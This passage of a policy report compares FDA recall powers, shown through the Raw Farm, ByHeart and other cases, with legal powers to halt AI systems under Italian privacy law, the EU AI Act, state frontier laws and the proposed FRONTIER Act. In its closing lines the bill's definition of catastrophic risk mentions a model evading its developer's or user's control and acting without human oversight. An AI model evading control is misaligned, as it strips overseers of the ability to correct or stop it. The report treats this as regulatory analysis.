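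The seven-out-of-seven brand match is less conclusive than it sounds, because Raw Farm is the country's largest raw milk producer. If, for illustration, 80 percent of raw dairy customers in the affected areas bought its products, the chance that seven random customers would all name it is 0.8^7, or about 21 percent. At a 50 percent share, the chance is below 1 percent. The interviews are much more persuasive when combined with the sequencing, since a common source that reached people in California, Florida and Texas would have to be a widely distributed product.

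Raw Farm relied on its own tests, and its founder, Mark McAfee, said its laboratory had 14,000 negative results for the period when people fell ill. Those results are some evidence in the company's favor, but a test can miss bacteria present in only part of a batch. The government's later samples could not settle whether the cheese that patients ate was contaminated, because that cheese would have been off the market by the time their infections were confirmed, as Food Safety News' *Raw Farm recalls cheese linked to E. coli outbreak* (2026) points out.

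The FDA tested 19 cheese samples and found *E. coli* O157:H7 in one, but the strain matched an earlier outbreak, in which no patient had reported consuming Raw Farm products. The cheese had not been shipped, and McAfee argued that further aging would have inactivated the bacteria. In July the FDA published a summary confirming the company's raw milk and cheddar as the source of the later outbreak, according to an update to Food Safety Magazine's *Raw Farm Recalls Unpasteurized Cheese While Denying Link to E. coli Outbreak* (2026). Inspectors had also found unsanitary handling and poorly maintained equipment.

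The FDA did not need a positive test to act, because section 423 requires only a reasonable probability. Congress also expected some orders without laboratory proof, since it required the annual report to describe any recall in which no test confirmed the contamination. According to Consumer Reports' *Food Policy Insider* (2026), the agency acknowledged that the interviews and other epidemiological evidence were strong enough.

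#### Did the FDA threaten an order?

The FDA probably sent the cheese company a formal offer to let it recall its cheese voluntarily, but it has not published a letter. Consumer Reports wrote that the FDA admitted it had begun the mandatory recall process, without explaining when it did so or why it was reluctant to finish. That process formally begins with the finding and the offer, but the agency's public updates describe only recommendations that the company remove its cheese voluntarily. If the FDA did send a formal offer, it should appear in the report for fiscal 2026, which ended in September.

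Raw Farm issued its recall 18 days after the FDA's March 15 announcement. The company had already refused the first request by then, so the time from request to recall was slightly longer. Food Safety News puts it at 21 days.

Section 423 could have worked faster. Suppose the FDA had sent a formal offer on Monday, March 16, with the same two-business-day deadline it gave Kasel:

- Raw Farm's answer due: March 18
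- Cease-distribution order: March 19
- Hearing: by March 21
- Recall order: as early as Monday, March 23

Shipments would have stopped two weeks before the actual recall, and the recall order would have come ten days before it. The delay may have done little harm, since the last known illness began on February 20, before the FDA announced the outbreak. But officials could not have known that in March, when they were still receiving reports of new cases and some of the cheese would not expire until September.

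#### Why there was no order

The FDA gave no reason. At a House hearing on April 29, Steven Mandernach, who heads an association of state and local food officials, called the decision "unusual". He also said that firms very rarely refuse a recall during a serious outbreak (Henderson 2026, *Raw Farm E. coli Outbreak Ends*). If so, the small number of orders is not surprising in itself, and the better measure is what the FDA does when a firm refuses.

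An unnamed industry source told Consumer Reports that fear of lawsuits drives many of the FDA's recall decisions. Raw Farm could plausibly have fought a recall order in court, since it had thousands of negative tests to cite and stood to lose about $1.5 million worth of cheese.

Some lawmakers suspected political favoritism. Kennedy is a longtime Raw Farm customer, according to the ten members' joint statement, *DeLauro, Food Safety Caucus to Raw Farm, FDA* (Rosa DeLauro's office, 2026). No public evidence shows that he intervened, but only he or the Commissioner, who reports to him, could have ordered the recall. The limit on delegation kept the decision from career officials, who would have faced less suspicion whatever they decided.

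FDA records label the recall "Voluntary: Firm initiated", according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall H-0765-2026* (2026), a copy of one entry. A recall by a company that found a problem itself and acted the same day would get the same label, so any count based on these labels will overstate how willingly firms act.

Members of the Food Safety Caucus offered to strengthen the recall power if the FDA asked. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might consider how long a firm should have to comply with a voluntary recall. Section 423 lets the FDA set a deadline once it makes a formal offer, but does not limit how long the agency can keep asking informally. The HHS inspector general has faulted the FDA for lacking procedures to make voluntary food recalls start promptly.

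### Cosmetics

Congress copied most of this design for cosmetics, including the required offer of a voluntary recall, in the Modernization of Cosmetics Regulation Act of 2022. It allowed ten days for the hearing instead of two, presumably because cosmetics don't spoil as quickly as food. The cosmetics power also covers more labeling violations than the food power, which covers only those involving allergens.

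On December 18, 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on how it would use its power to order cosmetic recalls, and it took comments until February 17, 2026. It expects most cosmetic recalls to remain voluntary. Wiley Rein's *FDA Explains Its Mandatory Cosmetics Recall Authority* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the evidence the agency may consider: inspections, laboratory samples, patterns of illness, reports of serious injuries, consumer complaints and the vulnerability of users, such as infants or pregnant women. The FDA also notes that a cosmetic may count as adulterated if the company lacks adequate evidence that it is safe. An uncontaminated product could therefore meet that part of the legal test for a recall, though the FDA would still have to show probable serious harm.

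The list also includes a firm's failure to recall the product voluntarily. That failure is a good reason to issue an order but poor evidence that the product is dangerous, since a firm may refuse because it believes its product is safe. If the FDA treats refusal as evidence of danger, a firm will weaken its own case by disputing the science. The written offer will at least create a dated record of what the agency asked for and how the firm replied.

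## Why the FDA relies on voluntary recalls, and how well they work

The FDA prefers to ask for a recall even when it has the power to order one. Its reasons are mostly practical, and some would apply no matter how much legal power Congress gave the agency.

### Why the FDA asks first

The FDA usually doesn't know where a product went. Each business in the supply chain holds only its own sales records, so the agency needs the maker's help to begin a recall. The maker notifies its direct customers, and they notify theirs, a step that FDA investigators call a sub-recall. Food factories that register with the FDA must generally keep a written recall plan, according to an FDA letter to the food industry (2025). Having the company carry out that plan is quicker than having officials write another.

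The company also often learns of the problem first. FDA officials told GAO that they review 2 to 4 million reports of device problems a year, or roughly 8,000 to 16,000 every working day. A manufacturer sees far fewer reports, all about its own products, and can test the parts itself.

Even willing firms have trouble with their records. *The Food and Drug Administration's Food-Recall Process*, a 2017 audit by the health department's internal watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, found that some firms had given the FDA incomplete or inaccurate customer lists. A firm ordered to recall a product may help even less, as when Triangle Pharmanaturals left federal and state officials to track down its kratom.

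Ordering a recall also takes time, staff and proof. Before the FDA can order a food recall, its scientists must complete a health hazard evaluation like the one for devices. The inspector general examined 30 voluntary food recalls. In 14 of them, the FDA did not rely on an earlier evaluation of a similar product, and in 12 of those 14, the company began its recall before the FDA finished its evaluation. For those 12, the FDA took a median of 111 days, and as long as 343, to complete the evaluation after learning of a possible hazard. It therefore could not have ordered these recalls before the companies began them.

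FDA staff also disagreed about how much proof an order required. The agency's interim procedures, in use since December 2012, did not list the factors to consider. Some staff thought the evidence of serious harm had to be "water tight", although Congress required only a reasonable probability. Staff who hold that view will rarely propose an order.

The FDA told the auditors that it needs stronger evidence when a firm hesitates to recall a product than when the firm agrees promptly. But a reluctant firm may also be slow to provide the information the FDA needs. In a recall of nut butters by nSpired Natural Foods, at least 14 people became ill. The agency knew about the salmonella contamination for 161 days before the company agreed to act, and finished its hazard evaluation on day 222.

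A public warning needs much less preparation. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA warn the public about a product that, in the agency's opinion, involves imminent danger to health or gross deception of consumers. Informa Pharma Intelligence's *FDA's Present Authority To Require Post-Market Corrective Action* compares this power with recalls and repair orders, and concludes that publicity gives manufacturers "virtually no due process protection", which seems to make it the agency's favorite option. The article, from a trade publisher, is sympathetic to device makers, but the law professor Lars Noah reached a similar view in *The Little Agency That Could* (2008). He argued that publicity may be more effective than a threat to sue, because a lawsuit requires a judge. Companies often prefer a voluntary recall because it gives them more control over what the public hears.

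A warning can prompt a manufacturer to act within days, but that action may not be enough. In 2022 the FDA wrote to health care providers about silicone breathing tubes that could block a patient's airway. Two days later, GAO reports, the manufacturer sent its customers a safety notice with updated instructions. In July 2024 the company told customers to stop using the devices, after receiving 77 complaints of harm ranging from weak breathing to brain injury and death.

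Refusing a recall also increases a company's legal risk. FDA regulations call for seizure or other court action when a firm refuses a requested recall. Selling contaminated food is illegal even without a recall request, and a company that keeps selling it after a warning can hardly claim ignorance to a prosecutor or an injured customer's lawyer. The inspector general describes the case of Oasis Brands, whose cheese contained *Listeria*, a bacterium that can cause fatal infections. The owner agreed to suspend production and shipping, then had more cheese packaged and distributed despite knowing that it had tested positive. The company took 81 days to recall everything, and the owner later pleaded guilty to delivering adulterated food with intent to defraud and was sentenced to 15 months in prison.

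The FDA also has reason to avoid a court case it might lose, though the evidence for this motive is mostly indirect. The agency needs the Justice Department's cooperation to sue, and *Litigating Authority for the FDA* (2022), a law review article, describes FDA enforcement policy as the product of many individual decisions, each open to negotiation. So the FDA cannot be sure that the government will follow through on a threat to sue. Other companies would also learn from a defeat how weak the threat was. Noah cites three court decisions from 1974 to 1981 to support the claim that the FDA generally could not order recalls, although a judge in 1978 read the law as allowing a court to order one.

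A regulator can benefit when companies are unsure of its powers. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), an influential book on how governments get businesses to comply, points out that even a large company finds it expensive to work out which penalties an agency could actually impose, so the agency can bluff. A court ruling that the agency lacks a power makes that bluff harder to repeat.

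For a long time the FDA did not want a broader recall power. Noah quotes Eugene Pfeifer's 1984 explanation that the agency "realistically" feared Congress would attach slow and burdensome procedures, and that companies generally complied with requests anyway. That fear proved reasonable, given the device recall process that followed in 1990. But FDA officials have since complained about lacking the power to order drug recalls, so the old preference cannot explain the agency's behavior today.

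### Pressure without an order

A firm that gives in to an FDA request usually loses its chance to have a court examine the agency's evidence, because there is no order to appeal. If the firm sues over a warning letter instead, the FDA typically argues that the case is premature because it has made no final decision, and courts have usually agreed. Noah found only one exception based on purchasing. In 1992 a judge let Den-Mat challenge the FDA because the FDA's letter would have led federal agencies to stop buying Den-Mat's products. The judge thought this would in effect "seize" everything the company normally sold to the government.

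Companies may also give in because they expect to need the FDA's approval for something else. Noah cites a survey, reported in *Forbes* in 1993, in which 84 percent of respondents had not pressed potentially legitimate complaints for fear of retaliation. The survey doesn't show whether the FDA actually retaliated. When a House committee investigated claims of retaliation two years later, Representative John Dingell said that a fuller review of five cases showed the accusations to be "decidedly premature". Still, fear alone is enough to discourage a firm from using a good defense.

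Noah's *Governance by the Backdoor* (2014) extends the objection to cases where the FDA asks only for something it could have ordered, because the company still loses the procedural safeguards that come with an order. Brito (2014) adds that agencies often choose informal methods to avoid review by the rest of the executive branch, and is especially critical of threats that an agency could never enforce. In 1977 the FDA proposed limits on its own use of publicity, but it never adopted them and withdrew the proposal in 1991.

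The legal scholar Tim Wu argues in *Agency Threats* (2011) that threats are most useful when an industry is changing rapidly and the facts are unclear, such as after the invention of a new technology. He finds informal methods much harder to justify in a settled industry.

Under Wu's test, the case for voluntary recalls is mixed. Food processing is a mature industry and officials know a great deal about salmonella, which favors formal orders. But every outbreak begins with uncertainty about which product is responsible and how far it has spread, and an early request lets a company stop sales while investigators find out. If the FDA is still only making requests months later, after laboratory tests have confirmed the contamination, that uncertainty no longer justifies them.

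Noah's objection is strongest for firms whose products turn out to be safe. A firm with a contaminated product has no right to sell it, so when a threat speeds up the recall, the firm mainly loses the chance to delay. But nobody can reliably tell the two kinds of firm apart without examining the evidence, which is the purpose of a hearing. Informal pressure can also protect the FDA from criticism, because it may leave no public record of what officials asked for and when. In the Raw Farm case, for example, the agency has not published any formal offer.

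### When would a company refuse?

A simple model shows why most companies cooperate and a few don't. Suppose that a company cares only about money, and let:

- *V* be the cost of a voluntary recall
- *W* be the cost of the public warning that follows a refusal, including lost sales and lawsuits
- *M* be the additional cost if the FDA orders a recall
- *p* be the chance that the FDA issues that order

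The company refuses only if *V* > *W* + *pM*. The table works through two cases. All the figures are invented.

| | Large firm with many products | Firm with one product |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary recall (*V*) | $20 million | $2 million |
| Public warning (*W*) | $60 million | $0.5 million |
| Recall order (*M*) | $40 million | $2.5 million |
| Chance of an order (*p*) | 5% | 5% |
| Expected cost of refusing (*W* + *pM*) | $62 million | $0.625 million |
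| Cheaper choice | Recall | Refuse |

The large firm's recall cost is realistic. *Trends in Food Recalls* (Page 2018), a study for the Department of Agriculture, cites an industry survey of companies that had faced a recall in the previous five years. Of these, 29 percent put the direct cost between $10 million and $29 million. Lawsuits and damage to the brand would add to that.

In this example, the large firm would recall its product even if the FDA could not order a recall. A warning could hurt sales of everything the firm makes, so *W* alone is three times the cost of the recall.

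The one-product firm has much less to lose from bad publicity, perhaps because its customers are loyal or distrust the government. But recalling its only product would be very expensive relative to its size. It will refuse unless the chance of an order is high enough:

- Break-even chance: (*V* − *W*) ÷ *M* = (2 − 0.5) ÷ 2.5 = 60%

Knowing that the FDA can order a recall will not persuade such a firm, because the agency so rarely does it, but a formal letter might. If the letter raises the firm's estimate of the chance of an order to 80 percent, the expected cost of refusing is 0.5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = $2.5 million, and the firm does better to recall. This would explain why Kasel and USPlabs recalled their products within a week of receiving formal offers.

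Some firms may refuse even then. Suppose the one-product firm is worth only $2 million, so its owners can lose no more than that. If a warning costs it $0.5 million, an order can cost it at most another $1.5 million. If *p* is the probability of an order, refusing has an expected cost of 0.5 + 1.5*p* million dollars, which is less than the $2 million the owners would lose in a recall unless an order is certain. Raising the fine to $10 million would not change this. The FDA would have to threaten the owners personally with prosecution, or get a court to seize the goods. Triangle may have been in a similar position, since the FDA was trying to remove all kratom from the market.

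The model also assumes that a company chooses only once, but it can refuse now and agree later. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss research by Langbein and Kerwin on why a firm can gain by holding out, which postpones its costs and may get it better terms. Delay is more tempting with food because customers keep eating it, leaving less to recall. If they eat half of the one-product firm's stock during three weeks of discussion, the eventual recall might cost only $1 million. To prevent such delays, the agency has to raise the penalty as the refusal continues.

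Companies also have motives other than money. Ayres and Braithwaite advise regulators to start with persuasion because they found that many executives want to act responsibly, or at least to be seen that way. In the five years of device recalls that GAO reviewed, the maker identified the problem in 96 percent of cases. The share of willing recalls may be lower, because the FDA can record even a reluctant recall as initiated by the firm, as it did with Raw Farm. But most of these companies acted before the FDA had a specific case against them, so the model is mainly useful for the few that did not.

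### How quickly food companies act

The inspector general measured how long companies took to start a recall after the FDA first learned that a food might be hazardous. The auditors chose 30 of the 1,557 food recalls reported between October 2012 and May 2015. The FDA had put 23 of the 30 in Class I.

| Days from the FDA's first knowledge to the start of the recall | |
|---|---|
| Median | 29 |
| Average | 57 |
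| Fastest | 9 days before the FDA knew |
| Slowest | 303 |

The auditors chose cases for warning signs such as long delays, so these figures do not describe a typical recall. The figures also count time from when the FDA first heard of a possible hazard, when the agency may not yet have had enough evidence to know which products were affected.

Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA Commissioner, responded that companies start voluntary recalls within four calendar days of discovering a problem on average, according to Daily Intake's *OIG Report Finds FDA Recall Process Is Slow* (2018). The two averages can both be right. If all 1,557 recalls averaged four days and the 30 in the sample averaged 57, the other 1,527 would have averaged about three:

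- (1,557 × 4 − 30 × 57) ÷ 1,527 = 2.96 days

Gottlieb may have used different years or a different starting point, so this only shows that the figures are compatible. But the overall average is a poor guide to whether the FDA needs to order recalls, because it mostly reflects companies that were willing to act, while the power exists for cases where companies are slow.

The extremes in the sample show how much the timing of a recall depends on the company. A smoked salmon maker recalled its fish four days after the FDA told it that samples contained *Listeria*. Nutrex Research recalled a dietary supplement 303 days after receiving a warning letter about a new ingredient. It disputed that the product was unlawful and gave out free samples for more than eight months after the letter.

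Delays also weakened the FDA's supervision of ongoing recalls. In the 14 cases with new hazard evaluations, the agency was supposed to send each company a letter assessing its recall plan. It never sent two of these letters, and it sent the other 12 an average of 96 days after the recall began, by which time every company had already notified its customers. The FDA said it had given its advice earlier by phone and email. After an early warning from the auditors in 2016, it also set up a team to speed up decisions on difficult recalls. The audit covers recalls from before that change, so the FDA may have become faster since.

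### Who controls and checks a device recall?

The FDA cannot dictate the plan for a voluntary device recall, so it has to bargain with the company. Officials described several disagreements to GAO. One manufacturer did not want to issue a press notice that the FDA thought necessary. Others wanted to notify only doctors when the FDA wanted them to contact patients too. Another company proposed new instructions for a device that the FDA wanted removed, and agreed to remove it after emails and several conference calls.

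The FDA can publish its own warning if a company will not. Some of the organizations GAO interviewed said conflicting messages confuse people about how dangerous a device is and what to do with it. To impose its own plan, the agency would have to make the entire recall mandatory, even if the dispute were about a single letter to patients.

The FDA lacks the staff to fully check the results of recalls. Officials told GAO that they often skip reading companies' progress reports and visiting hospitals or distributors in person, and that closing recalls is a low priority, because they focus on Class I recalls and the early stages of the process. To close a recall, the FDA checks that the company has made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the device. Its policy is to close a recall within three months after the company completes it. The FDA missed that goal for 74 percent of the recalls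 it closed, even though GAO counted a recall as late only after 90 business days, which is more than four months. For Class I recalls, the average wait was 263 business days, about a year.

A company may have fixed or removed every unit of a dangerous device long before the FDA closes the recall. One trade group pointed out that the delay can harm patients, who may avoid a repaired device because its recall still appears to be open. But until the FDA reviews the records, the public largely has to take the company's word that the recall worked. Of the recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, 62 percent were ongoing when GAO analyzed the data. Most of these were fairly recent, but 880 began in fiscal 2022 or earlier.

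After reorganizing its recall work in October 2024, the FDA tried to hire three more recall staff and a contractor. A federal hiring freeze in early 2025 left the three posts empty, and the agency also lost the contractor. Officials told GAO that their workforce plans for 2023 to 2027 were obsolete. GAO recommended new workforce planning, and the department agreed.

Some parts of the process have improved. The average time to classify a Class I device recall fell from 45 business days in fiscal 2020 to 32 in fiscal 2024. In November 2024 the FDA began testing early alerts for some kinds of high-risk device, to warn the public before classifying a recall. In one case it published an alert three business days after the recall began.

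### ByHeart and the stores

A product can remain on store shelves even after the company recalls everything it has sold. On November 11, 2025, ByHeart recalled all of its infant formula during an outbreak of infant botulism, in which bacteria in a baby's gut produce a toxin that can cause paralysis. The outbreak sickened more than 50 babies in 19 states, according to Fortune (2025).

The FDA and its state and local partners then checked stores more than 4,000 times. They found recalled formula for sale at over 175 locations in 36 states, equal to about 4 percent of the number of checks. In one store it was still available more than three weeks after the recall began. Another discounted it in a promotion that started five days after ByHeart extended the recall to all its formula. Some stores put returned cans back on the shelves.

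The 4 percent figure is only a rough guide to stores nationwide, because officials may have focused on shops likely to have the formula. Some retailers failed to comply because they had not heard about the recall or could not tell which lots it covered. Others knew about it but removed only part of their stock or kept accepting deliveries.

On December 15 the FDA published warning letters to Walmart, Target, Kroger and Albertsons. It had spoken to Target on November 19 and sent seven follow-up emails between November 20 and December 8, but received no proof that the company had corrected the problem, according to Claims Journal's *Target, Walmart Get FDA Warning for Selling Recalled Baby Formula* (2025). In the letters, the FDA gave the companies another 15 working days to respond with plans.

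Ordering ByHeart to recall its formula would probably not have solved this problem, since the company had already recalled all of it and the FDA needed the stores to act. It was already illegal for stores to sell adulterated food, but many have no legal duty to keep a written recall plan, and the FDA could only encourage them to write one. The same thing had happened on a smaller scale in late 2023, when one retailer kept selling lead-contaminated fruit puree for children despite repeated FDA requests to remove it.

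### Does the threat work, or is the power too costly to use?

The small number of recall orders has two plausible explanations. The threat of an order may work so well that the FDA seldom has to carry it out. Or orders may take so much time and evidence, and carry so much political risk, that the agency avoids them even when a company is endangering people. We would see few orders in either case, so we can't tell from the count alone which explanation is right.

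Ayres and Braithwaite's book supports both possibilities. It describes a study of 96 Australian regulators, some of which had enormous powers, such as closing a business or taking over a bank, but hardly ever used them. The study called these regulators "benign big guns". Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator with strong powers can get results through persuasion, because companies know it could use those powers.

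They also warn that a penalty can be too severe to be a believable threat. A regulator whose only serious penalty is to take a television station off the air will not use it for an ordinary violation, and the station knows this. Their solution is an "enforcement pyramid", a series of increasingly severe responses. In their example, a regulator begins with persuasion and moves on to a warning letter, fines, prosecution, temporary closure and finally the loss of a license. It uses the milder responses often and the most severe ones rarely, but a company that keeps resisting can expect harsher penalties.

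For food, the FDA has something like this pyramid, moving from a request to a public warning, a formal offer, an order to stop distribution and then a recall order. For ordinary drugs, several of those steps are missing. If a request and a public warning fail, the agency has to go to court, begin a slow withdrawal or ask the Secretary to suspend approval. The gap is smaller for voluntary device recalls, where the FDA can recommend changes to a company's plan or take over the whole recall, but has no step in between. GAO recommended that the department assess whether the FDA needs a power in between, and the department said it would consider it.

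Looking at what happens when a firm resists is a better test than counting orders. The FDA's formal offers to Kasel and USPlabs suggest that a specific threat works. In the USPlabs case, the FDA finished its hazard evaluation about five days before sending the letter. But these are only two cases, and the FDA chose to send the letters when its evidence was already strong.

The slow cases suggest that the FDA finds it hard to make such threats. It had the power to order food recalls during Nutrex's 303 days and nSpired's 161 days. Yet by August 2016, according to the inspector general, the agency had started the mandatory process for food only twice. The FDA may have doubted that it could prove Nutrex's ingredient would probably cause serious harm, which would be a good reason to hold back. That explanation is weaker for nSpired, whose product contained salmonella.

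The two explanations therefore seem to apply at different stages. Once the FDA has its evidence and makes a formal threat, most companies comply. Assembling that evidence is expensive, so the agency makes few formal threats and spends a long time on informal requests. Companies that fear bad publicity comply with these requests, but others can delay a recall by weeks or months.

#### Comparing products

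Comparing recall totals for products with and without a mandatory recall power shows very little about the power's effect. The FDA can order recalls of devices and biologics, but it can order drug recalls only for controlled substances. In fiscal 2024 it counted 1,017 device recalls, 333 recalls of biologics and 318 of drugs. However, the United States has more than 190,000 distinct medical devices in use, and a device recall can be as minor as a software correction. A high number of recalls could also mean that companies are cooperative, that their products are often defective, or both.

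Voluntary recalls have worked better for some drugs than for others. Every ranitidine manufacturer complied with the FDA's request even though the agency could not order a recall, but FDA officials blamed the lack of that power for a slow recall of contaminated eye drops. Drug companies depend on the FDA to approve their next products, which gives the agency influence that it lacks over a small food company. This influence makes it hard to tell how much the FDA's formal powers matter, even when it has a strong one, as it did when Sarepta agreed to pause shipments of Elevidys.

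Meat is a more useful comparison. The Department of Agriculture's inspection service recommends recalls, and companies generally carry them out voluntarily, as they do for other food. If a company ignores a recommendation, the service can detain any of the product it finds on the market. So a regulator can routinely get companies to cooperate without ordering recalls. But the power to detain meat is itself a serious threat, so this comparison cannot show what would happen if the regulator had no power at all.

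#### Food before and after 2011

Food recalls became much more common around the time the 2011 law gave the FDA its new power. Page counted an average of 304 a year from 2004 to 2008 and 676 a year from 2009 to 2013. There are several problems with crediting the law for this increase.

The second period began two years before the law passed, and the totals include meat, which the law did not cover. Over the decade, companies sold more food, laboratories became better at detecting contamination, and a 2004 law required labels to list major allergens. Recalls for undeclared allergens nearly doubled, while the number of recalls for dangerous microbes did not rise significantly. One would expect recalls for microbes to have risen if the new power had made companies much more willing to recall contaminated food.

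A single contaminated ingredient can also cause many recalls. Page found that 22 percent of recalls in the decade happened because a supplier had recalled an ingredient. One large peanut or spice recall can therefore raise a year's total without any change in how willing companies are to cooperate.

The FDA had sent only two formal offers by the end of 2013, so the formal process cannot directly account for an increase of 372 recalls a year. The law could still have had an indirect effect, if companies acted sooner because they knew the FDA could now force a recall. Annual totals cannot show this, because they count each recall once, no matter how long the company took to act.

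The inspector general's office reviewed how the FDA handled pet food and imported food recalls before the agency had a general power to order food recalls. Its reports, in August 2009 and June 2011, found weak monitoring procedures, and its 2017 audit found weak procedures again. The new power therefore did not fix the agency's management problems. We can't tell from these audits whether recalls became faster, because the audits covered different products and the 2017 sample was not random.

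A convincing comparison would need the date of every FDA request for similar hazards before and after the change, including requests that companies refused. The FDA does not publish that information, and the inspector general found that the agency's recall database did not track everything needed to judge whether recalls were timely. The same gap exists for other regulators. In an abstract reprinted in Public Citizen's *Do administrative agency warnings encourage compliance with the law?*, the legal scholar Delcianna Winders calls published data on the effectiveness of agency warnings "virtually non-existent".

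FDA officials have given the best direct evidence that cost matters. When GAO asked whether they needed more authority over voluntary device recalls, they said it would have some advantages, such as less time spent negotiating the wording of recall notices. But they said that without enough staff and money, they might not be able to use a new power at all.

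## Powers to halt an AI system in current and proposed law

An AI halt power is a legal power to make a developer withdraw an AI system or stop offering, using or training it. The European Union gained two such powers in August 2026. The US Congress has not passed a bill that would create one, although members have introduced or drafted several. The clearest cases of a government taking a chatbot offline come from Italy, where officials used privacy law.

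### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, lets a national authority restrict or ban a company's processing of personal data. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so a ban generally means closing the service in that country.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued such an order against ChatGPT on March 30, 2023. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. The order took effect immediately, without a hearing, and gave OpenAI 20 days to report how it would comply. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day.

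The two sides then negotiated. On April 11 the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI added privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. It reopened the service on April 28, after ChatGPT had been unavailable in Italy for four weeks.

By contrast, the Garante's order against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did not lead to an agreed list of fixes within weeks. The Garante sent the company questions on January 28, 2025, and DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30 the Garante restricted DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' data with immediate effect. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The Garante had less influence over a company that denied its jurisdiction. DeepSeek had also published the weights (parameters)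 of its R1 model on January 20. Anyone can download and run them, and an order about DeepSeek's own handling of data does not affect those copies.

In both cases the Garante acted within days, but it had to find a privacy violation. It could not have used the same power against a chatbot that obeyed privacy law but helped people make weapons. It also could not have stopped a developer from running a dangerous model internally, unless the developer was processing personal data unlawfully.

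### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, separates general-purpose models from AI systems. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. An AI system is a finished product, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and may be built on a general-purpose model. National authorities handle most enforcement, but the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has exclusive jurisdiction over general-purpose models, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*.

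#### General-purpose models

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a model's provider, the company that puts it on the market, comply with its ordinary duties under the act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission may request a measure to reduce risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk to the EU. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers that the most capable models pose to such things as public health, safety or security. A request to withdraw or recall a model need only be "necessary and appropriate", as must every request under the article. Read literally, the article therefore lets the Commission request a recall on less evidence than it needs to request a measure to reduce risk. A court would probably not accept that reading, because EU law requires a measure to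 be proportionate to its purpose.

The power is stronger than the word "request" suggests, because a provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An FDA recall request carries no such penalty. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the measures as requirements and calls restriction, withdrawal and recall the most extreme of them.

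The AI Office can first investigate. Lawfare notes that the office may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, and that providers that refuse can be fined. Before requesting a measure, the office may also open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers during that dialogue to commit to reducing a systemic risk, the Commission can make the commitments binding under Article 93 and close the matter. A provider can avoid a recall this way, much as a food company can by accepting the FDA's formal offer.

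The dialogue is optional, but the act also gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance (Springlex, 2024, an unofficial copy of the act). Under that article, a company normally has at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. In urgent cases, the authority may act first and hear the company afterwards.

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2, 2026, and is not publicly known to have used the withdrawal power since.

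The power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model covers only its availability on the market. The article does not expressly let the Commission stop a company from training a model or using it internally, although the Commission might address either through a request to reduce a risk.

#### AI systems

Article 79 of the act covers AI systems and gives the first decision to national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that also police unsafe toys and machinery. The procedure has four steps:

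1. The authority has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and evaluates whether it complies with the act.
2. If the system does not comply, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The company has at most 15 working days, or less if another EU product law sets a shorter limit.
3. If the company does not do enough, the authority must take provisional measures. These can include banning the system from the national market or recalling it.
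4. Other countries and the Commission have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the act's outright bans. If nobody objects, the measure stands and the other countries must also act against the system.

Article 82 lets an authority act against a system that complies with the act but is still dangerous. The company gets a chance to respond first, except in urgent cases, as it does under Article 93.

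This procedure has also applied since August 2, 2026, and no authority is publicly known to have used it to ban a system. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Most of these duties will now begin in December 2027, but those for AI inside regulated products will begin in August 2028. Until then, national authorities will have fewer violations to act on. The postponement does not affect the Commission's power over general-purpose models.

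### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models. None of these laws lets an official order a developer to stop offering or training a model.

- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.
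- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.
- **Illinois's SB 315** takes effect at the same time and has similar rules. In 2028 it will add annual independent audits, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in July 2026 as a first for a state.

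New York came closest to enacting a halt power. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the law, and the final version dropped the prohibition. Even under the earlier version, the attorney general would have had to enforce the prohibition in court.

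An incident report under these laws might reveal an urgent danger, but the official who receives it would need some other power to act on it. The state could warn the public, pressure the developer, or ask a judge for an injunction under a more general law.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill in Congress is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill with four cosponsors on July 23, 2026 (LegiScan, 2026).

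#### What counts as catastrophic and imminent

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

- Help someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, beyond what is publicly available
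- Carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- Evade the control of its developer or user

"Imminent" means that the risk is "present or impending". This gives more guidance than the drug statute, which does not define its emergency term, but the Secretary must still decide how soon counts as impending.

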